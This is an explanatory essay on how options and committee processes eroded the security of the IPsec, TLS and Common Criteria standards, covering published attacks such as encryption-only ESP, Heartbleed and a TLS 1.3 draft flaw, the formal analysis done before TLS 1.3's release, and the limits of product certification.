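ESP also has a "NULL" encryption setting, which leaves the data readable. Two computers that want to authenticate their packets without hiding them therefore have four ways to do it, which differ in what they protect from tampering.

| Protocol | Transport mode | Tunnel mode |
|---|---|---|
| AH | Payload and most of the header | Whole original packet and most of the new header |
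| ESP with NULL encryption | Payload only | Whole original packet |

AH covers only "most" of a header because routers legitimately change some fields in transit.

ESP allows the opposite choice too, which is to encrypt packets without authenticating them. This encryption-only setting is the option that researchers later broke.

### The case against options

Ferguson and Schneier (2003) reviewed the 1998 version of the standards in February 1999 and reported their findings in *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec*. According to O'Reilly's *Report on IPSec*, the US National Security Agency requested the review. They found IPsec a great disappointment, mainly because of its complexity, but still considered it the best protocol of its kind. They blamed the complexity on the committee process, because committees add options to satisfy their factions. They preferred contests between small teams,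 like the one NIST was then holding to choose a new encryption standard.

Ferguson and Schneier also explained why weaknesses in a security standard are hard to find. Developers find most faults by running their software and fixing whatever fails. A security hole doesn't make anything fail, so testing this way seldom finds it. Experts have to look for it by hand, which is slow and expensive, and they have more to check with every option added to the standard.

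They illustrated the problem with a simple count. If a system has *n* options with two settings each, the number of pairs of options that could affect each other is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

and the number of possible configurations is 2^*n*. Ten options give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. An eleventh raises these to 55 pairs and 2,048 configurations, so one more option doubles the work of anyone trying to check every configuration. With 20 options there are over a million.

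Ferguson and Schneier acknowledged that real systems are not quite this bad, because some options don't affect each other. If a designer splits ten options evenly between two fully independent modules, each module has 10 pairs and 32 configurations. A reviewer then has to check 20 pairs and 64 configurations, instead of 45 and 1,024. But the modules in most real systems are not fully independent. Ferguson and Schneier gave AH as an example, since it authenticates headers that belong to another network layer and so depends on how that layer works.

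The count also measures places where a weakness could be, whether or not one exists. The review's claim that actual weaknesses rise just as steeply is plausible, but it is based on the arithmetic rather than on a comparison of simple and complex systems.

The review recommended removing transport mode, removing AH, and making ESP always authenticate. The reviewers argued that tunnel mode could do everything transport mode did, and that compressing the repeated header would save most of the extra bandwidth it used. Without transport mode, AH would no longer be needed either. They wanted authentication to be compulsory partly because many administrators know that they need "encryption" but not which other services they need, so they would probably pick encryption alone and think their network was secure.

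### Kent's reply

Reactions in the IETF's working group ranged from anger to agreement, according to O'Reilly. Stephen Kent, who wrote the 1998 ESP standard with Randall Atkinson, answered a version of the review line by line.

He objected mainly that the options served different needs. Gateways had to use tunnel mode, which two computers communicating directly rarely needed. AH could protect header instructions that machines along the route needed to verify, while ESP kept the contents private to the two ends. Authentication-only ESP took less computing than AH. The working group had debated whether to keep it, and the debate ended when vendors who had built both agreed that it was worth having.

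Kent also thought encryption without authentication had legitimate uses. Some applications check their own messages for tampering, and a second check in IPsec takes more time and space. The check added 12 bytes to each packet, which would mean 20 percent more data for a phone call that sent 60-byte packets over a slow wireless link. He wrote that the working group had known administrators might misconfigure such options, and had compromised between imposing safe choices and letting people make their own mistakes.

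The reply is convincing on several points. Ferguson and Schneier complained that the documents never stated what IPsec was meant to achieve, but *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent and Atkinson, 1998) lists the services ESP provides, starting with confidentiality. Kent also knew networks from practice, whereas the reviewers admitted they did not know typical implementations well. An option that looks redundant to a cryptographer may be very important to a gateway operator.

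Kent defended the standard, but his first-hand account is some of the best evidence that insistent committee members could get provisions into it. He agreed that one option, which let an application choose a mode for each packet, was unnecessary, and said it was included because one participant was adamant about it. He also saw little point in a rule that made products reject certain weak keys. He said people who did not understand the cryptography had argued loudly for the rule until they got it. He blamed the committee process in both cases.

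His defence of encryption-only ESP was weaker. An expert who knows that an application checks its own messages might use the setting safely, but the 1998 standard required every product to offer it to everyone.

### How researchers broke encryption-only ESP

Encryption without authentication may not even keep data secret, because an attacker who can alter packets may be able to make the receiver reveal their contents.

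The 1998 standard required every product to support an older cipher, DES, in a mode called cipher block chaining. The sender divides the data into blocks and mixes each one with the encrypted version of the block before it. The receiver recovers each block as follows:

*P*ᵢ = *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

Here *C*ᵢ is an encrypted block, *P*ᵢ is the original block, and *D* is decryption with the secret key. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. If an attacker flips one bit of *C*ᵢ₋₁, the corresponding bit of *P*ᵢ flips when the receiver decrypts the message. The attacker can therefore make precise changes to the data without the key and without being able to read it.

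In the example of the company with two offices, tunnel mode encrypts each packet's original header, including the destination address, which an attacker can often guess. By flipping the right bits, the attacker changes that address to that of a machine they control. Without authentication to reveal the change, the gateway decrypts the packet and might send the readable contents to the attacker. Flipping those bits also scrambles the previous block, so many attempts may fail before one gets through. A gateway can stop this simple version of the attack by checking decrypted addresses against its rules. A check by the application would be too late, because the gateway has already sent the packet to the wrong place.

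The first published attacks on encryption-only ESP in real software, by Paterson and Yau in 2006, relied on flaws in the Linux version of IPsec. Degabriele and Paterson (2007), in *Attacking the IPsec Standards in Encryption-only Configurations*, point out that any product that followed the standard should have prevented those attacks. A supporter of the standard could therefore blame Linux rather than IPsec.

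Degabriele and Paterson removed that defence with attacks that broke encryption-only ESP in any product that complied with the standard, so following every requirement correctly did not keep this traffic secret. The attacker needed only to eavesdrop on encrypted traffic and inject packets into the network, without knowing any of the original data. Degabriele and Paterson called the attacks efficient and realistic, and tried them on a variety of implementations.

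This is strong evidence that a weak option can defeat a standard's own goal. Confidentiality was the first service on ESP's list, and this setting failed to provide it to anyone who relied on the setting alone, however sound the rest of IPsec was. Degabriele and Paterson could therefore judge the standard by its own goal. Networks that used ESP with authentication were not open to these attacks, and traffic that an application had already encrypted would have kept that protection. The experiments show what an attacker could do, but they do not establish how many networks used the setting or whether criminals or spies ever exploited it.

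### How much of the blame belongs to complexity and committees

The attacks support the review's advice to make authentication compulsory more clearly than they support its theory about complexity. Encryption-only ESP is dangerous on its own, so a reviewer could find the problem without working through pairs of options. Kent and Atkinson had already warned in 1998 that using encryption alone could expose traffic to active attacks, citing a 1996 paper by Steven Bellovin, whom they thanked for his part in the work.

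Using ESP for encryption and AH for authentication is a better example of options interacting. Ferguson and Schneier thought this was the one situation in which it made sense for ESP not to authenticate. *Cryptographic Algorithm Implementation Requirements and Usage Guidance* (Wouters, Migault et al., 2017) reports that researchers later showed some configurations of this combination to be insecure. The revised standard, *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005), also warns that applying AH before encryption does not necessarily keep data confidential when an attacker can alter it. An administrator could therefore turn on both protections and still be exposed, which is the kind of problem the review warned about.

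Encryption-only ESP seems to have become compulsory because two parts of a large project were poorly coordinated. Kent's list of legitimate uses explains why the working group allowed it, but not why every product had to support it. Kent and Atkinson explain that two computers negotiate which services to use, and that products had to support a "NULL" choice for each service to be consistent with the negotiation. In his reply to the review, Kent added that the design of the negotiation protocol had not always fitted well with the rest of IPsec. This doesn't fit the idea of factions trading favours very well, since complexity can cause such problems in a committee without anyone demanding a favour.

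The setting does not look like a late addition either. The 1995 version of ESP was an outline that separate documents completed, and the number of these documents grew until the authors decided to write a fuller standard. The 1998 text added authentication to ESP itself, but as an option. The committee thus kept something unsafe while it improved the rest. There is no sign that the 1995 version protected traffic better, so the weak option is not a clear case of safety erosion under the definition used here.

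Government policy also weakened the 1998 standard. Kent explained that the working group had made DES the mandatory cipher, despite its short keys, because vendors could not get permission to export products with a stronger one. A small team of designers selling to the same customers would have faced the same restriction.

On some questions the committee's judgement was better than its critics'. Ferguson and Schneier wanted IPsec to authenticate the original data and then encrypt it. IPsec does the reverse, which Kent defended because it lets a receiver discard forged packets before decrypting them. The 2005 standard's warning about AH cites later work by Krawczyk that counts against the order the reviewers preferred. Although they criticized IPsec's options, the reviewers also asked for one that would let administrators who set keys by hand turn on protection against replay, in which an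 attacker records a genuine packet and sends it again. The working group had decided against this because products might lose track of which packets they had seen.

Ferguson and Schneier's first lesson was that committees should not develop cryptographic protocols. IPsec can't support such a broad conclusion. The two reviewers had also examined several similar protocols, and all of them fell further short of their goals than IPsec did. A fair test would compare committee designs with small teams' work on equally demanding problems, and would account for researchers looking harder for flaws in widely used standards.

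### From requirement to ban

The IETF did eventually adopt the review's advice on authentication, but it took almost two decades.

| Standard or guidance | Encryption without authentication |
|---|---|
| Kent and Atkinson, November 1998 | Every product must support it |
| Kent, December 2005 | Products may support it |
| Wouters and colleagues, October 2017 | Nobody may use it |

The 2005 revision made support for the encryption-only service optional ("now a MAY, not a MUST"). Paterson and Yau presented their attack in 2006, so its publication cannot have prompted the change. The revision warned more clearly than before that encryption alone would generally protect only against attackers who listen without interfering. But it kept the option because leaving out authentication could make IPsec considerably faster and might still be safe if another layer handled authentication.

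ESP became safer in 2005 even though the document grew from 22 pages to more than 40. Changing one verb did more to reduce this danger than the added material did. Kent added longer sequence numbers for fast connections, dummy packets to hide traffic volume, and support for newer ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in one step. Some of these were new options, which Ferguson and Schneier would presumably have disliked.

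Making encryption-only ESP optional was still only a modest improvement. It helped customers whose vendors dropped the feature, but products that kept it still complied with the standard. After Degabriele and Paterson published their attacks, the IETF had good evidence that the warning was not enough, but ten more years passed before Wouters and colleagues wrote that encryption without authentication "is not effective and MUST NOT be used".

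Such delays occur partly because products from different vendors have to keep working together. Wouters and colleagues explain that the IETF normally withdraws an algorithm by downgrading it from "must" in stages, which gives vendors time to update their products, unless there are strong security reasons to move faster. This is sensible for a cipher that is slowly becoming outdated, but harder to justify for a setting that researchers have already broken in every compliant product.

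Banning encryption without authentication also had fewer drawbacks by 2017. Ciphers that encrypt and authenticate in one step had become the fastest way to do both, which weakened Kent's argument about speed, though very small packets still had to carry the extra bytes for authentication. The 2017 guidance also advised against using ESP and AH together because it was slower and took more space. But the IETF did not follow the review's advice to remove AH and transport mode. The 2005 standard kept transport mode, and the 2017 guidance still covered AH.

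The most damaging analysis of IPsec came after vendors had built the standard into their products, when correcting it was slow and awkward. When the IETF designed TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that secures most websites, it tried to avoid this problem by inviting researchers to attack the drafts before it published the final standard.

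## TLS 1.3: removing features and analysing the design before release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects the connection between a browser and a website. Netscape released its predecessor, Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in 1995, and the IETF took over the work a year later. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999 and revised it twice, as TLS 1.1 in 2006 and as TLS 1.2 two years later. Each version built on the one before, and researchers found serious weaknesses in all of them.

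The IETF wrote TLS 1.3 between 2014 and 2018, removing many old features and asking researchers to look for flaws before publishing it. The IETF had also written the earlier versions under rough consensus, so a new decision rule can't explain the change in approach.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser (the client) and the server choose their algorithms and agree on secret keys. The server proves its identity with a certificate. The client can do the same, though most people's browsers never do. The two sides then use the keys to encrypt data and detect tampering. The core safety goal is to keep the data secret and unaltered, and to prevent anyone from impersonating either side, even if an attacker controls the network between them.

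### Repairs that did not last

The IETF used to design a version of TLS, release it, wait for someone to break it and then patch it, according to van der Merwe's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018). She wrote the thesis's history of TLS with Kenneth Paterson, one of the researchers who broke encryption-only ESP. Many of the attacks she describes exploited known weaknesses.

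| Attack | What it exploited | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky 13, 2013 | Tiny differences in how long a server took to check a message | TLS 1.1 had knowingly left a small timing difference |
| Triple Handshake, 2014 | Several kinds of handshake used together | The IETF had patched a related attack after 2009 |
| Logjam, 2015 | Deliberately weak "export-grade" keys | TLS 1.1 had dropped them, but most servers still accepted TLS 1.0 |
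| DROWN, 2016 | A flaw in how servers handled RSA encryption, on servers that still accepted SSL 2 | Daniel Bleichenbacher had published the original attack in 1998 |
| SLOTH, 2016 | Signatures using MD5, a weak hash function | Researchers had shown how to attack MD5 in 2005 |

Some repairs caused new problems. After the 2011 BEAST attack on one encryption mode, many sites switched to the RC4 cipher. Cryptographers had long known that RC4's output was not quite random, and several teams, including van der Merwe's, used patterns in it to recover passwords and login cookies. The IETF deprecated RC4 in 2015.

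SLOTH is the clearest case of an added option eroding safety. Earlier versions of TLS used MD5 together with another hash function, SHA-1, for signatures. TLS 1.2 allowed a single function instead, which could be a stronger one such as SHA-256 but could also be MD5. Although the change improved security for people who used stronger functions, it reduced security wherever software accepted MD5, because an attacker could exploit that to impersonate a client.

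The committee was not responsible for every failure. It had removed export-grade keys years before Logjam, which worked because server operators kept old versions running. Compatibility also made some repairs harder. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept an old RSA message encoding, although a safer one existed, so that they could work with earlier versions. Van der Merwe mainly criticises the people who wrote and deployed TLS for tending to wait for a working attack before they replaced weak features.

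Waiting was sometimes less reckless than it looks in hindsight, because some attacks affected few people. When researchers announced the Triple Handshake attack, Google engineer Adam Langley told people not to panic, explaining that it affected only sites that asked clients for certificates in a particular way and some specialised protocols (The Register, 2014).

### Heartbleed

The best-known TLS failure came from a small extension. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Williams, Tüxen and Seggelmann, 2012) defined it for two purposes. The extension let either side check that an idle connection still worked without starting a new handshake, and it helped DTLS, a version of TLS for less reliable networks, determine the largest packet the route could carry.

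To check a connection, one side sends a heartbeat message containing arbitrary content and the content's length. The other side must send back an exact copy of the content. Seggelmann's June 2010 draft, *TLS/DTLS Heartbeat Extension*, already included this rule.

OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, did not check that the number was true. An attacker could send one byte of content and claim it was 65,535 bytes long. The server would return that byte and the next 65,534 bytes in its memory, which could contain passwords or the server's private key. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked. The bug, called Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014, the same day OpenSSL's developers released a fix. Netcraft (2014) found the extension enabled on 17.5 percent of the secure sites it surveyed, which used about half a million certificates. It warned that attackers with stolen keys could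 impersonate those sites or decrypt their traffic.

The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's code. RFC 6520 told software to discard any message whose stated length was too large, as JoelJacobson pointed out in a forum post, *RFC 6520 and the OpenSSL Heartbleed bug share the same author*. Robin Seggelmann, one of the standard's three authors, had also written the OpenSSL code, so clearer wording would probably not have prevented the bug. JoelJacobson also hints that someone added the weakness on purpose, but he gives no evidence, and an honest programmer can easily forget a length check.

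The decision to add heartbeats still mattered, because sites without them were safe from the bug. Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014) scanned the million most popular websites nine days after the disclosure. Of the sites that supported secure connections, 63 percent did not support heartbeats, though some may have turned them off in response to the bug. Another 32 percent supported them safely, and 5.2 percent were still vulnerable.

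Most websites had little use for heartbeats. They used ordinary TLS, which runs over a protocol that already resends lost data, and the packet-size feature was only for DTLS. If the committee had limited the extension to DTLS and OpenSSL had followed that limit, the same coding mistake would have exposed far fewer websites.

### What TLS 1.3 removed

The working group removed the features behind many of the earlier attacks.

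| Removed from TLS 1.3 | Reason |
|---|---|
| Key exchange with a fixed RSA or Diffie-Hellman key | A stolen key could unlock old traffic, and RSA had led to repeated attacks |
| RC4 and older ways of combining encryption with authentication | Lucky 13, BEAST and the attacks on RC4 |
| Compression | The CRIME attack of 2012, which used the size of compressed data to work out secrets |
| Renegotiation, a new handshake inside an existing connection | The 2009 attack and Triple Handshake |
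| Signatures using MD5 | SLOTH |

The change to key exchange closed known holes and also limited the damage from a stolen key. In the old RSA method, the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key, so someone who records the traffic and steals the matching private key years later can decrypt all of it. In its ordinary handshake, TLS 1.3 creates fresh keys for each connection, so stealing the server's long-term key does not reveal earlier conversations, a property called forward secrecy.

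Forward secrecy makes it harder for organisations to monitor their own networks. A bank could previously record its internal traffic and decrypt it later with a copy of the server's key, for example to investigate fraud. With TLS 1.3, it has to collect the data at the server or save the keys for each connection. This is inconvenient, but the old method also allowed anyone who stole the server's key to decrypt recorded traffic. Keeping it as an option would have left this weakness on every server that used it.

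TLS 1.3 also gained features, partly because of commercial pressure. In 2013 Google designed a faster way to set up secure connections, and the working group wanted to reduce delays too. On a first connection, a client using TLS 1.2 must wait two round trips to the server before sending data, while a client using TLS 1.3 waits only one. If a round trip takes 0.1 seconds, this cuts the wait from 0.2 seconds to 0.1. A returning client can also use a new "early data" mode to send data in its first message.

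### How researchers checked the drafts

For TLS 1.3, the working group looked for flaws in the protocol and fixed them before release. It published its first draft in April 2014, and two teams soon published security proofs for the fifth draft. The seventh draft borrowed heavily from a simpler protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed and analysed in detail. In February 2016, researchers and the people writing the standard met at a workshop to discuss whether the design was ready.

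The working group also made the protocol easier to analyse. TLS 1.2 used the same keys for the last messages of the handshake and for the data that followed, which complicated proofs about either part. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys, so researchers can study the two parts more independently. A committee that only patches known flaws would have little reason to make this change, because the benefit doesn't depend on any particular attack.

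Some teams wrote mathematical proofs that breaking TLS 1.3 would require solving a problem believed to be hard, while others used automated tools. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) used the Tamarin tool to study the tenth draft. They described each step a client or server could take as a rule. They assumed that an attacker had full control of the network and could read, change, delete or repeat any message, but could not break the encryption itself.

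The researchers then formally stated each security goal, such as "only the client and server know the keys". Tamarin starts from a state where the goal has failed and works backwards through every sequence of steps that could have led there. Any possible sequence it finds is an attack. If there are none, the goal holds in the model, however many connections run at once.

TLS 1.3 was too complicated for Tamarin to analyse without help. Its search could loop forever, for instance because a client can resume a connection any number of times, so the researchers had to prove many smaller results to guide it. The work took roughly six person-months. They found that the tenth draft met its goals in every combination of handshakes they modelled.

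### An attack on delayed authentication

The researchers then added a feature that the working group planned to include next. It let a server request a client's certificate after the connection was open, for example when a visitor to a public site clicked on a page for staff. The client would prove its identity by signing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the handshake messages.

With this addition, Tamarin found an attack that used another feature, resumption, which lets a returning client reconnect with a secret key saved from an earlier visit. Suppose Alice connects to a server run by Charlie, who is dishonest, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. Alice and Charlie save one key, and Charlie and Bob save a different one. Charlie makes sure both keys have the same label.

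When Alice returns, she sends Charlie the label and a new random number, *a*. Charlie sends both on to Bob, as if he were resuming his own connection. Bob replies with a random number, *b*, which Charlie forwards to Alice. The two connections now have different keys, but the parts of their handshakes that are included in the hash are identical.

Charlie next asks Bob for something that requires a certificate. Bob asks him to prove who he is, and Charlie passes the request to Alice. She is willing to identify herself to Charlie, so she signs

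*H*(*a*, *b*, label, Alice's certificate)

where *H* is the hash function. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob. Bob calculates the same hash from his own connection, accepts the signature and believes that he is talking to Alice. Charlie has the keys to both connections, so he can now send requests in her name and read Bob's replies.

The remedy was to include the check value from the "Finished" message, which ends each handshake, in the hash that Alice signs. This value is calculated with a secret key. Alice's connection and Bob's have different keys, so their check values, *F*₁ and *F*₂, also differ. Alice signs a hash calculated from *F*₁, but Bob expects one calculated from *F*₂ and rejects her signature.

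Scott (2015) reported the attack in *Revision 10*, a message to the working group's mailing list on 31 October, and the next draft included the fix. The analysis may not deserve all the credit, because somebody had already proposed signing the Finished message. But Cremers and colleagues report that the working group had not realised this change was essential. If the attack had not been found, a later editor might have removed the change as unnecessary.

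The attack illustrates the danger that Ferguson and Schneier saw in IPsec's options. Resumption was secure in the tenth draft, and the attack appeared only when the researchers combined resumption with delayed authentication. Another team analysed the same draft at about the same time and found it secure. They missed the attack, presumably because delayed authentication was not yet officially part of the draft.

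The 2015 attack was much easier to fix because TLS 1.3 was still a draft, and only the draft had to change. Triple Handshake, a similar attack, became known six years after the IETF published TLS 1.2, when servers all over the world were running it.

### What the proofs left out

A proof covers only the protocol version and features in its model. The TLS 1.3 drafts changed so often that many analyses became outdated within months. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) analyses draft 21, which differed so much from draft 10 that it required a substantially new model.

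The new analysis confirmed most of the security goals but found another problem with delayed authentication. A server could reject a client's certificate without telling the client, so the two sides might disagree about whether the client had proved its identity. This could cause security errors in applications that relied on the two sides agreeing. Another team's analysis of the 18th draft had missed the problem because it did not cover delayed authentication.

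The early-data mode had a known weakness. An attacker who copies a client's first message can send it again, and the server may act on it twice. This does no harm if the message is a request to load a news page, but a customer who sends an instruction to pay £50 could pay £100. Under the 21st draft, applications had to provide their own protection. After researchers described a way to repeat messages from a client that had already proved its identity, the working group added further warnings.

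Stephen Kent had similarly defended encryption-only ESP by arguing that another layer could provide the missing check. The risk is smaller in TLS 1.3 because the weakness affects only early data, which a server can refuse. But developers who turn on early data for speed may not know which of their requests are safe to repeat. The working group accepted this new option, which gives up some protection for speed, even while removing many old ones.

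Analysing a design also doesn't show that programmers have implemented it correctly. A model of the heartbeat extension would have included the rule to discard messages with a false length, so the proof would have succeeded even though OpenSSL ignored the rule. To address this, some researchers wrote TLS 1.3 software and proved properties of the code itself. One team did this for the part that encrypts data and showed that its software worked with Chrome and Firefox.

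TLS 1.3 also could not protect connections that still used older versions. Early in 2018, about 90 percent of the popular sites in one regular survey still accepted TLS 1.0. TLS 1.3 includes a defence against attackers who try to force a connection back to an older version, but the defence only works if both sides support TLS 1.3.

The case for analysis before release is strong, although the evidence comes mainly from people who took part. Van der Merwe helped to find the 2015 attack and was an intern at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. She acknowledges that the tools were not mature when the IETF designed earlier versions and that few academics were involved. The designers of TLS 1.3 could also learn from years of published attacks. Comparing it with earlier versions therefore can't show how much the new process would have achieved in 1999, but the process did uncover the serious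 flaw behind the 2015 attack in time to fix it.

### Who decides what needs analysis

The working group now has a formal analysis triage team to judge which proposals need this kind of study. In 2026 the team's role became part of an argument about quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the Diffie-Hellman method that TLS 1.3 uses to agree on keys. A newer method, ML-KEM, is designed to resist such a computer. The working group was considering a hybrid of the two methods and a standalone version that used only ML-KEM.

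By early June, the researcher Nadim Kobeissi had shared a formal analysis of the hybrid and standalone versions on the working group's mailing list. It found that the hybrid stays secure unless an attacker breaks both ML-KEM and Diffie-Hellman, which is a good reason to prefer it. One participant objected that the hybrid depends on ML-KEM alone against a quantum computer, just as the standalone version does. That is true if the computer can break every Diffie-Hellman key, but the hybrid would still help if someone found an ordinary flaw in ML-KEM before such a computer existed.

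The working group labelled the hybrid "recommended" and standalone ML-KEM not recommended, but a label only protects people whose software suppliers follow it. The IETF's IPsec group had made a similar compromise in 2005, when it kept encryption-only ESP as an option but warned against it. Standalone ML-KEM is a much better option than encryption-only ESP, since nobody in this debate claimed to have broken it.

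Participants also disagreed about the working group's process. Lee (2026) complained on the mailing list that the chairs had declared consensus when there was none, and wanted formal analysis before any future recommendation. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that some supporters of the standalone version were working to undermine security. Sardar (2026), replying the next day, described months of dispute and several appeals. He objected that a volunteer who did formal analysis for the group had needed to write a whole draft just to argue that a proposal should go to the triage team. He thought the triage team should decide whether analysis was necessary and what it might reveal.

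Lee's rule would be simple to apply, but if every small extension needed months of expert work, useful security improvements would also have to wait. A triage team can reserve that work for proposals that change how keys or identities are handled, provided that proposals reach it without a dispute. Coding mistakes would still need a different kind of check. Another participant in the June discussion offered to write a list of faulty messages that developers could use to test their software, and Sardar welcomed the idea. A similar test, using heartbeat messages with a false length, would have exposed Heartbleed.

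## The Common Criteria: evaluating the security of computer products

Researchers could analyse TLS 1.3 because the IETF published the whole design. Buyers of operating systems and firewalls usually cannot see the source code, so they have to trust someone else's inspection. Since the late 1990s, many governments have used an international standard called the Common Criteria for such inspections. An accredited laboratory tests a product against written claims about its security, and a government body certifies the result.

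The Common Criteria is the closest precedent for an AI evaluation framework. For years, vendors could largely decide which features and attackers an evaluation covered. The United States and other member countries later restricted those choices, partly to make certificates easier to compare.

### From the Orange Book to ISO/IEC 15408

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense sorted computer systems into security classes, using a document called the Orange Book for the color of its cover. Each class specified the features a system needed and how thoroughly evaluators had to check them. European governments had their own criteria. The Common Criteria combined the American and European criteria, and ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC 15408.

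The new standard separated what a product should do from how thoroughly a laboratory checks it.

| Element | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Protection profile | Often a government agency | Security requirements for a type of product |
| Security target | The vendor | Claims about one product and the environment it will run in |
| Assurance level, 1 to 7 | The vendor, within any limits in the profile | How much analysis and testing the laboratory does |

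*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the American version of the scheme. Every vendor had to write a security target, but the target didn't have to follow a protection profile. A laboratory tested the product against the target. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST had set up in 1997, then reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate.

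A high assurance level therefore reflects how carefully someone checked the vendor's claims more than how ambitious those claims were. Suppose one vendor claims only that its firewall stops accidental misuse, and the product passes at level 4. Another claims that its firewall stops skilled attackers, and the product passes at level 2. The second firewall may still be the better choice for a bank. Higher levels also require tougher attempts to break the product, so they partly reflect its strength, but the laboratory still works within the vendor's description of the product and its surroundings.

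From July 2002, US policy required agencies to choose evaluated products for national security systems, with some exceptions. The committee that issued the policy warned that being listed as certified did not by itself make a product secure. Agencies were supposed to read the security target and decide whether it suited their needs.

### Windows 2000 at level 4

Microsoft received a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after what Microsoft (2002) called a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The evaluation used NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements for general-purpose operating systems. It required much the same protection as the Orange Book's C2 class. A system had to identify its users, control who could open which files and record what people did.

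The profile suited a friendly, well-run workplace, and NSA stated its limits plainly.

| Subject | What the profile assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They cooperate, and any attempts to break in are casual or accidental | Determined, well-funded attackers |
| Administrators | They are competent, careful and honest | Full protection from malicious administrators |
| Networks | Every connected system has the same management and security rules | Connections to systems that nobody has reason to trust |
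| Premises | Only authorised people can reach the equipment | Physical tampering |

The profile also does not fully address malicious developers. It contains no list of threats, because NSA derived its objectives from an organisation's security policies instead.

*Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a critique by the Johns Hopkins University computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, turned these assumptions into advice for buyers (EAL4 stands for "evaluation assurance level 4"). They should not connect the system to the internet, use email on it or install software from anyone they did not trust completely. This ruled out the way most people used a computer in 2002. Shapiro thought the certificate gave buyers good reason to believe that Windows met the requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate.

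Shapiro acknowledged that no more complete operating system profile existed at the time and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better by this standard. Microsoft could still have made stronger claims in its own security target, and it did add some. The evaluation covered features beyond the profile, including encrypted network connections, but these did not remove the assumption about who would attack the system.

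NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes a slightly less friendly environment, in which users might try to bypass the security controls or exceed their permissions. But the validators also assumed trustworthy administrators and a network under one management, so Shapiro's warning about the internet still applied.

### Was it only paperwork?

Shapiro also criticised level 4 itself, comparing an evaluation at that level to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is present but never checks the numbers. Microsoft, by contrast, said its laboratory, SAIC, carried out "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

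Neither account fits NIAP's report very well. SAIC installed five configurations of Windows 2000 and ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each. It also ran Microsoft's manual tests on a selection of configurations, and wrote its own tests where Microsoft's seemed inadequate. That is much more than checking paperwork, and the Common Criteria also required a laboratory doing a level 4 evaluation to examine part of the source code. But most of the tests in the report checked whether security functions worked when a program called them, and the reviewers of IPsec pointed out that this kind of test seldom finds security holes.

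The profile required only level 3, but a profile's level is a minimum, and a vendor can ask for more. Windows 2000 was certified at level 4. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure* saw a contradiction between the two levels and guessed that Microsoft had added just enough to qualify for the higher one. Microsoft's extra effort led to a more thorough check, but the system did not have to withstand a more dangerous attacker.

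The same participant thought readers should take the profile's "moderate" risk to mean low risk, because the term became standard before computers were routinely online. This is probably the best explanation of what went wrong. The dangers grew while the requirements stayed roughly where they had been in 1985. NSA had preserved the protection of the old C2 class, so the profile is not a case of safety erosion as defined here.

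Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, defended the scheme by arguing that people overstated what a level showed about security. He noted that protection profiles were optional, took a lot of work to write and had not caught on as their designers had probably hoped. He was right about what a level meant, but the designers of a scheme that summarises years of work in one number should expect buyers to compare the numbers, just as they might compare the overall grades of AI chatbots.

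### What the auditors found

Level 4 evaluations were expensive and slow. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, puts a level 2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and a level 4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. The laboratory data that GAO collected show lower costs, no more than $350,000 for level 4. Besides paying the laboratory, vendors had to prepare documents before testing could begin, which GAO reported took about six months on average.

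Part of the cost came from scope creep. GAO found that evaluations were more expensive because vendors tended to include elements in their security targets that agencies might not need. Each extra element gave the laboratory more to examine. Vendors might add them to win customers in several markets or to make their certificates look more impressive.

Vendors could also narrow the scope of an evaluation. If a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. The product could then be certified and sold with the flaw, as long as the vendor fixed any flaws in the remaining features. A buyer who read the security target might notice that a feature was missing, but the laboratory's report was not public and NIAP published only a summary.

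The queue was also growing. About 20 products were in evaluation in fiscal year 2002. In February 2006 there were 142, about two years' worth of new entries at the rate of five to seven a month. NIAP had lost about ten of the experts who checked the laboratories' work, and each replacement took one to two years to train. *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, a list from January 2009, gives dates of October 2006 and April 2009 for a level 4 evaluation of a Check Point firewall, which suggests the evaluation was expected to take about two and a half years.

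Delays can harm security because software changes faster than a laboratory can test it. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed. An agency that had to buy from the list might therefore end up with older software. A vendor could ask NIAP to validate only the changes in a new version, but first had to join a separate programme.

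### What they could not measure

GAO did find some benefits. NIAP officials said that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved the way they developed software. Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported some benefit, most often help with deciding what to buy.

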